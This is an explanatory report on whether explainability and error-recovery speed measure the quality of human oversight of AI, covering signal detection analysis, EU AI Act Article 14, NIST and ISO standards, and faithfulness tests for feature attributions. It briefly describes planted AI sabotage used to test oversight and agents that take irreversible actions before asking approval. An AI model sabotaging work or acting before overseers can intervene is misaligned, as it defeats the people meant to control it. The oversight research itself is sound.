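# Explainability and error-recovery speed as measures of AI oversight quality

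## What oversight quality means and what a proxy measure must show

Human oversight of an AI system means watching what the system does and stepping in when it is causing harm or about to. Examples include a radiologist who checks an image-reading program's findings and an engineer who can halt a software agent mid-task. Some laws require oversight, most prominently Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, and it is a common answer to the worry that AI systems make mistakes.

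Oversight quality is how far human monitoring and intervention reduce the likelihood and severity of harm from an AI system. The EU's data protection supervisor, the EDPS (2025), warns that adding a person to a decision process does not in itself lead to better outcomes, so anyone who relies on oversight needs a way to judge its quality. Because quality is hard to measure directly, proxy measures stand in for it, and two are fairly easy to collect. One is explainability, the degree to which people can get an understandable account of why a system behaved as it did. The other is error-recovery speed, or how quickly a system returns to correct operation after a fault.

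### What an overseer is supposed to achieve

That definition follows Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, a framework that came out of a 2025 seminar of computer scientists, psychologists, lawyers and philosophers. They describe oversight as a deliberate human activity with two parts, monitoring and intervention. Monitoring means observing the system's behaviour against a benchmark, such as a performance threshold or a professional norm. Intervention is what the overseer does when monitoring reveals a risk, such as correcting an output, halting the process, passing the case to someone else or sending the model back for retraining. They judge oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. By this standard, even an overseer who carefully reads and understands every output achieves nothing if her actions don't change what happens to anyone.

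One of their examples is a tool that reads head scans for bleeding. A radiologist overrides a wrong finding for one patient. A clinical safety officer looks for patterns in the tool's errors, which may lead the hospital to restrict the tool to certain groups of patients. Both oversee the same system, but the radiologist works in minutes and the officer over a much longer period, so a single time measurement would describe at most one of them.

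Gaube and colleagues distinguish three forms of effective oversight, each more demanding than the one before:

- Handover: the human takes over when the system fails or reaches the limit of its competence. She needs enough awareness of the situation to do so safely.
- Error detection: the human notices that the system is behaving inadequately and decides whether to override it.
- Synergy: the human overrides the bad outputs and leaves the good ones alone, up to the point where the pair does better than either would alone. Here the overseer's own mistakes count too, since overriding a correct diagnosis is another way to hurt a patient.

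Evidence about one form of oversight doesn't necessarily apply to another. Someone who can take the controls quickly after an alarm may still be poor at noticing a confident wrong answer that sets off no alarm.

Gaube and colleagues look at results, while Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, ask what a person needs in order to achieve them. They take risk mitigation to be the main aim of oversight and name four conditions for effectiveness. The overseer needs *causal power*, the ability to change what the system does or what follows from it. An overseer with a broken stop button lacks this power, as does one whose overrides the organisation ignores by default. She needs *epistemic access*, which is enough knowledge of the situation to see the risk and know which action would reduce it. She needs *self-control*, the ability to choose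 a course of action and follow through. Sterz and colleagues give the example of someone who monitors a fleet of autonomous vehicles and finds the work so dull that any normal person's mind would wander. She also needs *fitting intentions*, which here means that she wants to reduce the risk. They argue that the first three conditions are together enough for moral responsibility, so they summarise effectiveness as moral responsibility plus fitting intentions.

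Both proxies seem narrow compared with these four conditions. Sterz and colleagues mention that explainability could arguably improve one of them, epistemic access. Quick recovery is relevant to another, causal power, but only if a person caused it. An overseer who has a clear explanation but a broken stop button cannot prevent anything. Even with a working button, she is unlikely to do much good if her employer pays her by the number of cases she clears; Gaube and colleagues list productivity targets that reward rapid acceptance of AI output among the things that undermine oversight.

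### Why nobody simply counts the harm prevented

The obvious alternative to a proxy is to measure the real thing. For oversight this turns out to be hard, for several unrelated reasons.

Serious harms are rare, so detecting a change in their rate takes many cases. Suppose that one output in 10,000 causes serious harm and that a new oversight design cuts this to one in 20,000. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level, a hospital would have to log roughly 470,000 outputs under each design. Few organisations have that many comparable cases, and the model may well change before they finish collecting them.

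Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, point out that fairness has several definitions that cannot all hold at once, so a test of whether overseers catch unfair outputs has no agreed ground truth. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, give an example in which a hiring system selects three of ten women and four of ten men for interview. The selection rates are 0.30 and 0.40, so the women's rate is 75% of the men's, which signals unfairness by the standard the system's provider has set. But selecting one more woman would close the gap. The overseer or her supervisor will often have to decide whether the shortlist is unfair, and if the overseer lets it stand, an auditor can record either a sound judgement or a missed harm.

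The deepest difficulty is that successful oversight removes its own evidence. When an overseer blocks a payment, nobody gets to see what the payment would have done. Some comparison has to supply the missing half, and Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose a few for the special case of AI systems that do AI research:

- Give the same tasks to AI systems alone and to human-AI teams. If the human's part is mostly to oversee and the team still does better, the oversight is adding something.
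- Look back over finished work and compare the share of defective outputs at different levels of oversight.
- Instruct an AI system to sabotage work in a sealed test environment and count how many attempts the organisation's oversight catches.

All of these are worth doing, but each has limitations. Reviewers presumably look hardest at the riskiest work, so heavily reviewed code could contain more defects than code nobody read, even if the reviewing did a lot of good. Planted sabotage has a known answer, but it measures what Chan and colleagues call oversight capacity, the ability to oversee. They separate this from the oversight an organisation actually achieves, since a company may have the ability but not use it, to save money or time. The work involved is a problem for all of these methods. Chan and colleagues rate the look-back comparison as the most laborious of the oversight measures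 they recommend to companies, and Langer, Lazar and Baum add that results from one setting may not transfer to the next.

By comparison, explanations and recovery times are much easier to obtain. A developer can produce an explanation for every output before anything has gone wrong. Operators already have timestamps in their logs, and small faults are common enough for them to average recovery times.

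There is also a plausible causal argument for each proxy. The argument for explanations is that a person who can see why a system made a decision will notice when the reason is bad. The argument for recovery speed is that if an error does damage at a steady rate *r* for a time *T*, the total damage is *r* × *T*, so halving *T* halves the damage. This is roughly true of a service outage, but not of a leaked patient file, where most of the damage happens at the moment of the leak and *T* makes little difference. Both arguments are therefore hypotheses about how a proxy relates to harm, and they need to be tested.

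### Four questions for a proxy

Construct validity is a term from psychological testing for the degree to which a measure captures the concept whose name it bears. A spelling test can be an excellent test of spelling and a poor test of intelligence. For a measure that stands in for oversight quality, the matter comes down to four questions:

1. Does it capture what it names?
2. Does it move with harm prevented?
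3. Can it improve while oversight worsens?
4. Does it survive becoming a target?

Explainability covers two properties, and an explanation can have one without the other. Faithfulness is agreement between an explanation and the process that actually produced the behaviour. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation seems to a person. Suppose a lending model rejects an applicant because of her postcode, but the text beside the decision cites her short credit history. The loan officer finds this sensible, so the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, and it hides the fault he was there to catch. Conversely, a complete printout of the model's internal arithmetic would be faithful but would convince no one. Researchers who ask people to rate explanations are measuring plausibility. To measure faithfulness, they have to intervene on the system, for instance by changing the postcode, holding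 everything else fixed and checking whether the decision changes.

Recovery speed is similarly ambiguous. A service that crashes and restarts itself in four seconds recovers quickly without any human action. This is good engineering and may well prevent harm, but it is not evidence about the person overseeing the service. A system can also be restored while its effects on the outside world remain. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), a study of language-model agents on long tasks, includes this among its failure patterns and proposes to measure the unrecovered effects. For example, an agent can restore every file it altered but cannot unsend an email to a customer. The study measures the delay before anyone detects an error separately, and a recovery time counted from detection excludes that delay. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a survey of agents that act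 in digital and physical settings, notes that if an agent asks for approval after it has already done something irreversible, the person has been notified but has no control. The survey recommends that evaluators record time along with detection, quality of intervention, cognitive load and recovery outcome.

Testing whether a measure moves with harm prevented requires varying the thing measured and recording what happens to harm, or at least to the number of errors that people catch. A correlation across companies would be weak evidence, since a company's general carefulness could produce both clear explanations and few accidents. *Challenges of Human Oversight* (Langer, Dachselt and colleagues), the report of the seminar behind the Gaube framework, suggests comparing different oversight designs and measuring whether people detect and override erroneous outputs, along with long-term outcomes.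 The number of errors caught is still a proxy, but it is much more closely related to harm than the clarity of an explanation is.

The most damaging of the four possibilities is that a measure improves while oversight gets worse. This can easily happen with recovery time, even if nobody cheats, because the average covers only detected errors. If a team stops noticing slow, obscure faults, the longest entries drop out of its log and its average gets better.

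Goodhart's law comes from the economist Charles Goodhart's observation about monetary policy that a statistical regularity tends to break down once the authorities use it for control. The same can happen to measures of AI oversight. If a regulator rewards developers for clear explanations, they can make the explanations match the system's workings more closely, or they can make the prose smoother, which is easier. A team whose bonus depends on recovery time can start the clock late and close the ticket early. Evidence that a measure tracked harm when nobody had a stake in it is therefore weaker once somebody does. Checklists are an extreme case, and Langer, Lazar and Baum give the example of an item for whether a stop button exists. They warn that such checklists let an auditor assume compliance when nobody has established that the oversight is effective.

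### Telling discernment from willingness to intervene

The closest most studies come to measuring prevented harm is measuring whether people catch errors, and even that is easy to measure badly. In *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) propose analysing error detection with signal detection theory, which the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes as a way to understand decisions under uncertainty, when the evidence is noisy. The theory separates a person's ability to distinguish two kinds of case from her tendency to give one of the two answers.

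Applied to oversight, it works like this. Every output is either harmful or sound, and the overseer either stops it or lets it through. A harmful output that she stops is a hit, and one that she lets through is a miss. A sound output that she stops is a false alarm. Each output gives her some impression of wrongness, stronger on average for the harmful ones, but the impressions vary and the two bell curves overlap. She intervenes when the impression passes some threshold. If *H* is the share of harmful outputs that she stops and *F* is the share of sound outputs that she stops, the two quantities of interest are, in the notation of Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*:

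- sensitivity, *d′* = Z(*H*) − Z(*F*)
- criterion, *c* = −0.5 × [Z(*H*) + Z(*F*)]

Z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, measured in standard deviations, so Z(0.5) is 0 and Z(0.98) is about 2.05. Sensitivity is the distance between the two curves, assuming they are equally wide. The criterion is the position of her threshold relative to the midpoint between them, and a higher value means she wants more evidence of a problem before she acts.

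Suppose an AI system produces 1,000 outputs, of which 50 are harmful. An overseer checks them without explanations, then checks a comparable batch in which each output comes with a fluent, persuasive explanation of why it is correct.

| | Without explanations | With persuasive explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful outputs stopped (of 50) | 40 | 25 |
| Sound outputs stopped (of 950) | 95 | 19 |
| Hit rate *H* | 0.80 | 0.50 |
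| False-alarm rate *F* | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Sensitivity *d′* | 2.12 | 2.05 |
| Criterion *c* | 0.22 | 1.03 |
| Harmful outputs let through | 10 | 25 |
| Correct decisions | 895 | 956 |

Her discernment has barely changed, but her threshold for stepping in has risen. The explanations reassure her, so she steps in 44 times instead of 135. Suppose she also decides faster and reports in a survey that she understands the system much better. Almost everything a manager would normally look at has improved, but the number of harmful cases she misses has risen from 10 to 25.

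Plain accuracy makes this worse, because it also rose, from 89.5% to 95.6%. With harm this rare, an overseer who stopped nothing would be right 95% of the time, more than five points better than the vigilant version of our overseer. According to the encyclopedia, "percent correct" mixes sensitivity with bias, and a test must include both kinds of case. Someone tested only on harmful outputs could get a perfect score by stopping everything.

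The numbers are made up, and they establish only that such a thing can happen. Thresholds do move without sensitivity in real experiments, as when Benk and Miller gave 290 people word puzzles and found that AI recommendations lowered the evidence they required before declaring a theme present, with no significant change in their ability to tell real themes from false ones. (A hit in that study is a theme correctly spotted, not an AI error caught, so the direction of the shift doesn't carry over to the example.)

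The change in the example makes oversight worse if only harm from the system counts. If needless stops also count, as they do under the synergy standard, the answer depends on how much damage each kind of error does. With the explanations, the overseer stopped 76 fewer sound outputs and let through 15 more harmful ones, a ratio of about five to one, so she has become worse at her job if a harmful output does more damage than about five needless stops. That is surely true for a tool that looks for bleeding in the brain, but it may not be for one that sorts holiday photographs, where the persuasive explanations could count as an improvement even though *d′* is slightly lower with them.

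## Explanation and intervention in laws and standards

Laws and standards already include provisions on explanation and intervention. To write them, the drafters had to describe good oversight in terms that a company could build towards and an inspector could check.

### Article 14 of the AI Act

Article 14 covers "high-risk" AI systems, a legal category that includes systems used in hiring, credit scoring and education. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers (the companies that develop the systems) must design them so that people can effectively oversee them in use (paragraph 1). Oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from foreseeable misuse (paragraph 2). The oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context (paragraph 3). The provider can build them into the system, specify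 them for the deployer (the organisation that uses the system) to put in place, or do both.

Explanation and intervention come in with paragraph 4. The provider has to deliver the system in such a way that overseers can, "as appropriate and proportionate":

- understand the system's capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on the system's output;
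- interpret the output correctly, taking into account the interpretation tools available;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene in its operation, or bring it to a halt in a safe state with a stop button or something similar.

Understanding, awareness and interpretation concern what the overseer knows, while overriding and stopping concern what she can do. These two groups roughly match what Sterz and colleagues call epistemic access and causal power. But all five are abilities, so a provider could probably comply with paragraph 4 even if nobody ever used the override. The point on automation bias is weaker still, because the overseer only has to remain aware of the tendency. A doctor can know about automation bias and still approve a wrong diagnosis.

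Article 14 sets no minimum score for explanations and no maximum time for interventions. It also does not explicitly require evidence that interpretation tools or stop buttons lead to better interventions, although a regulator could try to read such a requirement into the word "effectively" in paragraph 1.

The only quantity in the article is the minimum of two people required by paragraph 5. When a remote biometric identification system matches someone's face to a name, the deployer may not act on the match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. (EU or national law can waive this for policing, migration, border control and asylum where it considers the rule disproportionate.) Suppose that each checker wrongly confirms 10% of false matches. If their mistakes are independent, both will confirm a false match only 1% of the time. If the same blurry image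 fools them both, the figure could stay near 10%, even if they never speak to each other. Requiring a second checker also means that fewer true matches are confirmed. If each checker confirms 90% of them, again independently, the pair confirms only 81%.

### Later dates and missing standards

Article 14 does not bind anyone yet. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed it. It will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices. If a type of system is on the market before the relevant date, the duties apply only once its design changes significantly, but systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.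 The Commission can also limit some of the Act's requirements, including those of Article 14, for products where other EU law gives equivalent protection.

One reason the legislators gave for the delay was that the standards for high-risk systems were late, and in July 2026 they still described them as delayed. A provider that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the law once the EU has published the standard's reference in the Official Journal. What such a standard treats as adequate oversight will therefore become the practical test for most companies. *Article 14 AI Act*, from the consultancy ADVISORI, names EN 18229-1 as the coming European standard for human oversight. Langer and colleagues' 2025 paper on compliance testing also listed an international project, ISO/IEC 42105, as a committee draft, a stage at which national bodies can still change the text. If the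 European system ever adopts a numerical threshold or a demand for evidence, it will probably do so through a standard of this kind.

### NIST's framework

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a voluntary framework for managing AI risks. The framework's central part, the *AI RMF Core* (2023), sets outcomes for both explanation and response time. Under MEASURE 2.9, an organisation explains, validates and documents its model and interprets the output in context, "to inform responsible use and governance". Under MEASURE 2.6, it demonstrates that the system is safe and can fail safely, and that the remaining risk is within the organisation's risk tolerance. The safety metrics should reflect, among other things, "response times for AI system failures".

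NIST's companion guide, *Measure*, suggests actions for each item. For explanations, these include testing their fidelity (close to what the previous section called faithfulness), consistency and resistance to manipulation. The guide also suggests asking users and affected people whether explanations are accurate, clear and understandable, which mostly measures plausibility.

NIST had separated these properties before, in its 2021 report *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, which the guide cites. The principles are:

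- Explanation: the system supplies evidence or reasons for its outputs.
- Meaningful: the intended audience can understand them.
- Explanation accuracy: they correctly reflect how the system arrived at the output.
- Knowledge limits: the system operates only under the conditions its designers intended, and only when it has sufficient confidence in its output.

The loan officer who read a sensible but false reason for a rejection had an explanation that was meaningful but not accurate. Knowledge limits bear more directly on intervention, because a system that detects when a case is beyond its competence can pass it to a person.

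NIST suggests that organisations practise their incident response plans and measure response times and downtime as they do so. It also lists injuries and incident response times among the safety statistics to collect. An organisation that collected both could check whether faster responses were associated with fewer injuries, but NIST does not suggest that comparison in MEASURE 2.6.

NIST also suggests, under MEASURE 2.8, that organisations keep statistics on how often operators override the system. These statistics are hard to interpret as a measure of oversight. The EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) gives the example of VioGén, a Spanish algorithm that assesses the risk of domestic violence. An external audit found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. If the algorithm were wrong 5% of the time, officers could produce this figure by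 overriding every error and nothing else, or by overriding 5% of cases at random, which would let 95% of the errors through.

NIST sets no numerical thresholds for explanations or response times. Each organisation determines its own risk tolerance, and NIST states that the actions "do not constitute a checklist". The framework includes more on evidence than Article 14 does. MAP 2.3 includes documenting "construct validation", MEASURE 1.2 calls for regularly assessing whether metrics are appropriate and controls are effective, and MEASURE 2.13 calls for evaluating the metrics themselves. An organisation that took these items seriously would have to find out whether its explanation scores or response times predict good interventions. But none of the three mentions oversight specifically, and an organisation can skip them without breaking any rule. NIST is revising the framework.

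### Control and its transfer in ISO/IEC TS 8200

The most detailed treatment of intervention is *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024), a technical specification from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC that is usually cited as TS 8200. It defines control, in the engineering sense, as monitoring a system's output, comparing it with the expected output and taking corrective action when they don't match. The *controller* is the authorised human or other external agent who does this. A *control point* is a part of the system's interface where the controller can act, such as a switch or a software function.

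In a *transfer of control*, one agent releases a set of control points and another takes them over. ISO/IEC add that a transfer does not entail any application of control, so a person can receive the controls and do nothing with them. The *cost of control* is the resources used, such as time, energy and materials, plus effects on the world, including side effects. The specification treats the cost of a transfer separately.

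Under these definitions, a fast transfer of control may not be good evidence of good oversight, because the controller may be another piece of software and the transfer is often a small part of the delay. Suppose an AI agent managing a warehouse's orders starts to cancel valid ones. A supervisor notices after ten minutes, takes over in 20 seconds and spends two minutes working out what to restore. Halving the transfer time would save ten seconds out of more than twelve minutes.

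ISO/IEC also distinguish safety from correct operation. In their example, a credit system that blocks a loan because it wrongly predicted the risk of non-repayment is in a safe state but fails to operate as specified. The applicant may not consider this safe, and it may not count as safe under Article 14, which covers fundamental rights as well as physical safety. A system can also operate exactly as specified while in an unsafe state, so a measure of recovery time that stops when the system meets its specification again could stop too early.

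According to ISO/IEC, a system is controllable if it can represent its state to the controller and accept and execute the controller's instructions. It calls controllability a technical prerequisite of human oversight, so controllability roughly corresponds to the technical side of causal power.

The specification's introduction describes an ideal transfer as one that occurs within "reasonable" limits of time, space, energy and complexity and with minimal interruption, but it gives no numerical threshold for speed. The specification does leave room for evidence, because it has separate clauses for verification and validation. In engineering generally, verification checks whether a system meets its specification, and validation checks whether it does what its users need. A tester can verify a stop button by pressing it and timing how long the system takes to halt. To validate it, she would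 have to find out whether the actual overseer, near the end of a long shift, presses it when he should and only then.

ISO/IEC place functional and non-functional testing under verification and provide for retrospective validation. An organisation could use these processes to collect evidence about how well people intervene. But the basic criteria for effective control are that it works as intended, goes through the correct control points and has acceptable side effects. An organisation could meet all three without checking whether a short transfer time predicts a good intervention.

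### Checklists and empirical tests

Much of the EDPS paper, which does not claim to be a legal interpretation, warns against concluding that somebody is in control of a system because it has an explanation panel, an override function and a stop button. An inspector can quickly confirm that these features exist and might reasonably draw that conclusion, but the paper lists assumptions about human control that often turn out to be false. Two of them are that a system will hand over to a person in unusual situations and that operators have the authority and the means to override it.

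From 2014 to 2019, Poland's public employment service used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories that determined how much support they got. Advisors had formal authority to override the classification, which would have satisfied an audit that checked only whether an override existed. In practice, they had heavy workloads, little training and no clear guidelines on when to override, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides.

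The EDPS also questions the assumption that explainable AI improves oversight. It argues that explanations tend to clarify routine decisions and may not reveal when a case is beyond the system's capabilities. A coherent explanation can even make a flawed model seem legitimate. The EDPS still recommends that systems explain their decisions, but as one measure among many, along with training and enough time for review.

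Langer and colleagues describe regulators' options as a continuum from checklists to empirical tests of whether oversight works in a specific context. The table shows how the abilities in Article 14 might be assessed at each end. The checklist entries on training, automation bias and the stop button follow their examples, and the other entries are illustrations.

| Ability in Article 14 | Checklist entry | Empirical test |
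|---|---|---|
| Understand limitations | The overseer has had adequate training | How many cases outside the system's competence does she recognise? |
| Remain aware of automation bias | Someone has told her about it | How much worse does she do with wrong advice than with none? |
| Interpret the output | Every output comes with an explanation | Does she catch more errors with explanations than without? |
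| Override | An override function exists | What shares of wrong and of sound outputs does she override? |
| Stop the system | There is a stop button | In how many staged failures does she press it in time? |

Checklists are cheap, and auditors already know how to use them. But they give false assurance, and it is hard to decide when a checklist is complete. Langer and colleagues point out that one could add requirements indefinitely, for example on the overseer's skills or the maximum length of her shift, and that it is unclear how often an auditor should repeat the check. If the standards stay vague, almost any arrangement could count as compliant, and a company could always argue in hindsight that its approach was the best possible.

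Empirical tests address the right question but cost much more. Someone with a background in psychology or human-computer interaction has to design the study, run it and interpret the results. One study is often not enough for a reliable conclusion. It is also unclear whether a company should repeat the test after every software update or change of staff. Langer and colleagues worry especially about small businesses without a compliance department, which may avoid using AI if they can't tell whether they comply.

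The suggested compromise is to begin with a checklist and add an empirical test when the results are not clear enough. This would save money, but it would miss systems that the checklist clearly but wrongly passes. The Polish override would have passed unambiguously, so it would not have been tested. It would probably be better to choose which systems to test based on the severity of the possible harm, whatever the checklist shows.

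Tests also need far fewer cases if the tester plants the errors herself. Detecting a halving of a very rare harm took roughly 470,000 outputs per design in the previous section's example. To distinguish an overseer who catches 80% of planted errors from one who catches 50%, with the same statistical power and significance level, a tester needs about 40 planted errors for each. For 80% against 70%, she needs about 290. (Both figures treat every judgement as independent, which is optimistic when one person makes all of them.)

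A test session full of errors may overstate how well the overseer performs, though, because people become less vigilant when errors are rare, as they usually are in real work. The EDPS describes an X-ray screening technique, Threat Image Projection, that largely avoids this problem. It inserts fictional threats into the images at unpredictable intervals during ordinary shifts, and screeners learn immediately whether they caught or missed them. A similar technique could work for overseers of AI systems, provided that planted errors never reach real patients or applicants. It would measure only how well overseers catch the kinds of error that the test designers anticipated.

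## Tests of feature-attribution explanations

NIST's guide suggests that organisations test the fidelity of their explanations. Researchers have run many such tests on feature attributions, which score each part of the input by its influence on the output. The scores form a heat map (or saliency map) for a photograph and a ranked list of factors for a loan application. Either could be one of the interpretation tools that Article 14 mentions.

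### How gradients, LIME and SHAP score an input

The gradient of a model's output with respect to one input is the rate at which the output changes when that input changes slightly and the others stay fixed. A gradient heat map colours each pixel by this number. Among the many variants, *gradient × input* multiplies the gradient by the pixel's value, and *integrated gradients* adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one. *SmoothGrad* averages the maps for several noisy copies of the image. *Grad-CAM* takes the gradient at a late layer of the network, which gives a coarser map. *Guided backpropagation* discards negative gradients on the way back through the network.

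LIME and SHAP need no access to the model's internals. Both alter the input many times and observe the model's output (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019, *Fooling LIME and SHAP*). LIME fits a simple linear model to the results, giving more weight to the altered copies closest to the original. The linear model's coefficients are the features' scores. SHAP uses Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a payout among players. It replaces typical values with the input's actual values one at a time and averages each feature's effect over all possible orders. The scores add up to the difference between the prediction for this input and the average prediction.

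Suppose a lender computes risk as 3 × missed payments + 0.5 × loan size in thousands of euros. An applicant has missed two payments and wants €20,000, so her risk score is 6 + 10 = 16. The average applicant has missed 0.5 payments and wants €18,000, for a score of 10.5.

| Method | Missed payments | Loan size |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 3 | 0.5 |
| Gradient × input | 6 | 10 |
| SHAP | 4.5 | 1 |

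The SHAP scores are 3 × (2 − 0.5) = 4.5 and 0.5 × (20 − 18) = 1, and they add up to 5.5, the difference between 16 and 10.5. LIME would give roughly the same scores as the gradient because the model is linear.

The methods disagree about the main factor even though the model is a single line of arithmetic and every score is calculated correctly. The gradient gives the effect of one more unit, so it depends on the units. If loan size were measured in tens of thousands, its score would be 5 and it would rank first. Gradient × input compares the applicant with someone who has missed no payments and wants no money, while SHAP compares her with the average applicant. A loan officer who is told only that loan size is the main factor cannot tell which comparison produced that result.

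### Disagreement in practice

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. Of these, 22 almost always used several explanation methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. Most looked at which features ranked highest, in what order, and whether each counted for or against the outcome.

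Krishna and colleagues turned these criteria into six measures. The simplest, feature agreement, is the share of the top *k* features that two explanations have in common. In the loan example with *k* = 1, the gradient and gradient × input have an agreement of zero. In tests with six explanation methods on four real datasets, disagreement was common across types of model and data. The researchers also showed conflicting explanations to 24 data scientists and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, the data scientists either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know what to do.

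One interviewee had seen two explanations of the same prediction, a loan denial. A bankruptcy counted towards the denial in the first explanation and against it in the second. The interviewee would trust the prediction given the first explanation but not the second, so their trust depended entirely on the choice of explanation method.

When feature-attribution methods disagree about the same decision, a company that wants to look good can choose the most reassuring explanation. The disagreement alone doesn't show that any of the methods is unfaithful.

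### Scrambling the model

Ruling out methods whose explanations don't depend on the model narrows the choice. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed two tests for detecting such methods in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. In the first, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, starting from the output layer. In the second, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network until it had memorised over 95% of them, although it did no better than chance on new images. An explanation that depends on what the network has learned should change in both tests.

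The gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed when the researchers randomised parts of the network. The maps from guided backpropagation and from Guided Grad-CAM, which combines it with Grad-CAM, did not change however much of the network was random. Integrated gradients and gradient × input had mixed results. Their maps still showed the outline of a bird after several blocks had been randomised, because both methods multiply by the input image. But the signs, which show whether each pixel counted for or against the prediction, were scrambled, so the rank correlation with the original map fell to about zero when it included them.

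Adebayo and colleagues also ran an edge detector, a standard image-processing tool that uses no trained model, and its output looked strikingly similar to some of the heat maps. Someone judging those maps by eye could easily have accepted them as explanations, so the maps were plausible but not faithful.

In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) showed that random noise gets an excellent score on the test, since two maps of random noise have nothing in common. They also argued that a faithful map should sometimes stay the same. If a network's early layers do not respond to the surface of a lake, the later layers can't either, so scrambling the later layers should leave the lake blank on the map. In their comparison, guided backpropagation, which had failed the scrambling test, did better than the plain gradient at finding the regions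 whose removal changed the prediction.

The result also depends on the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images with several objects, only one of which determined the label, and both the plain gradient and guided backpropagation passed.

Researchers still use the test, but more cautiously. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026), which proposes a new way to explain image classifiers, includes it as a complementary diagnostic. *FedXCrop* (2026) applied it to a crop disease classifier, using 40 images of apple leaves. After the final layer was randomised, the correlation between old and new maps was 0.39 for Grad-CAM and 0.75 for SmoothGrad. SmoothGrad's correlation fell to between 0.20 and 0.32 only when earlier layers were randomised too. *FedXCrop* concludes that much of the SmoothGrad map comes from the structure of the image, so SmoothGrad's good record at pointing to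 diseased spots should be interpreted with care, but Binder's argument about early layers may explain part of the similarity. Failing the test is a reason to be suspicious of a method, while passing shows only that the method's output depends on the model in some way.

### Deleting and inserting features

Deletion and insertion scores come closer to measuring faithfulness. For a deletion score, a program removes the pixels that the attribution ranks highest, a few at a time, and records how quickly the model's confidence falls. A fast fall means the model relied on those pixels. For an insertion score, the program starts from an empty image and adds the highest-ranked pixels back, and a fast rise in confidence is good.

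However, a program that removes a pixel has to replace it with something, such as black, blur, noise or the average colour, and this choice affects the test result. Even for the one-line loan model, each attribution method does best on the test that uses the same comparison as the method. Setting a feature to zero lowers the risk score by 10 for loan size and by 6 for missed payments, so gradient × input ranks the features correctly. If the tester sets each feature to its average instead, the score falls by 1 and 4.5, and SHAP ranks them correctly. Adding the same small random amount to each feature favours the gradient.

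Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) proved in *Back to the Baseline* that, for linear models, which attribution methods score best on the deletion test depends on what replaces the deleted features. With zeros, the best methods include gradient × input and integrated gradients, but with uniform noise they are the plain gradient and SmoothGrad. They then tested over 15 methods on more than 2,000 photographs and found that the methods' deletion ranking depended heavily on the replacement.

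Unnatural inputs are a further problem. A classifier that wasn't trained on photographs with a black hole where a dog's head should be may lose confidence because the image is strange, even if the head was unimportant. The score then reflects both the lost evidence and the effect of an unfamiliar kind of image. Picard and colleagues found that this mainly affects insertion, which begins with an almost empty image. Insertion rankings were much more stable than deletion rankings, but 80% of the methods' insertion score came from images far from anything natural. None of the usual replacements for removed pixels both removed the information and kept the image realistic. With most of them, the model still assigned an object class with high confidence when the replacement filled the whole image.

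Krishna and colleagues mention a remedy called Remove and Retrain, in which the tester retrains the model without the supposedly important features so that inputs missing those features resemble its training data. However, people who need explanations often have no access to the model, and retraining produces a different model from the one whose decision they wanted to understand.

### Choosing a test

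Recent work has largely given up on finding a single correct score. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, show that three common measures can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. *Infidelity* measures how badly the attribution predicts the effect of altering the input. The other two measures concern the features that an explanation picks out. If *s* is the model's score for its decision, then:

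- sufficiency = *s*(whole input) − *s*(picked features only), and lower is better
- comprehensiveness = *s*(whole input) − *s*(input without the picked features), and higher is better

Suppose an applicant has a bankruptcy and an unpaid debt, and either is enough for the model to reject him with a score of 0.9. The explanation cites only the bankruptcy. With the bankruptcy alone, the model still gives 0.9, so sufficiency is 0, which is a good result. Without the bankruptcy, the debt keeps the score at 0.9, so comprehensiveness is also 0, which is a poor result. The explanation is enough for a reviewer who wants to know whether the rejection had adequate grounds, but not for the applicant, who may wait years for the bankruptcy to leave his record and then be rejected again because of the debt.

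Shanklin and colleagues therefore argue that a tester has to justify the measure by what the explanation is claimed to show and what its readers need it for. Their case study is the notice that US lenders must send when they deny credit, which lists the principal reasons. They examined a US bank's proposed procedure for choosing those reasons with a variant of SHAP. The legal setting supported some of the procedure's choices but left others unjustified.

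Some checks are too easy to be very useful. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of these methods, lists a check on whether the scores add up to the change in the prediction, but notes that methods designed to add up pass it trivially. In the loan example, the two SHAP scores would still add up to 5.5 if they were swapped.

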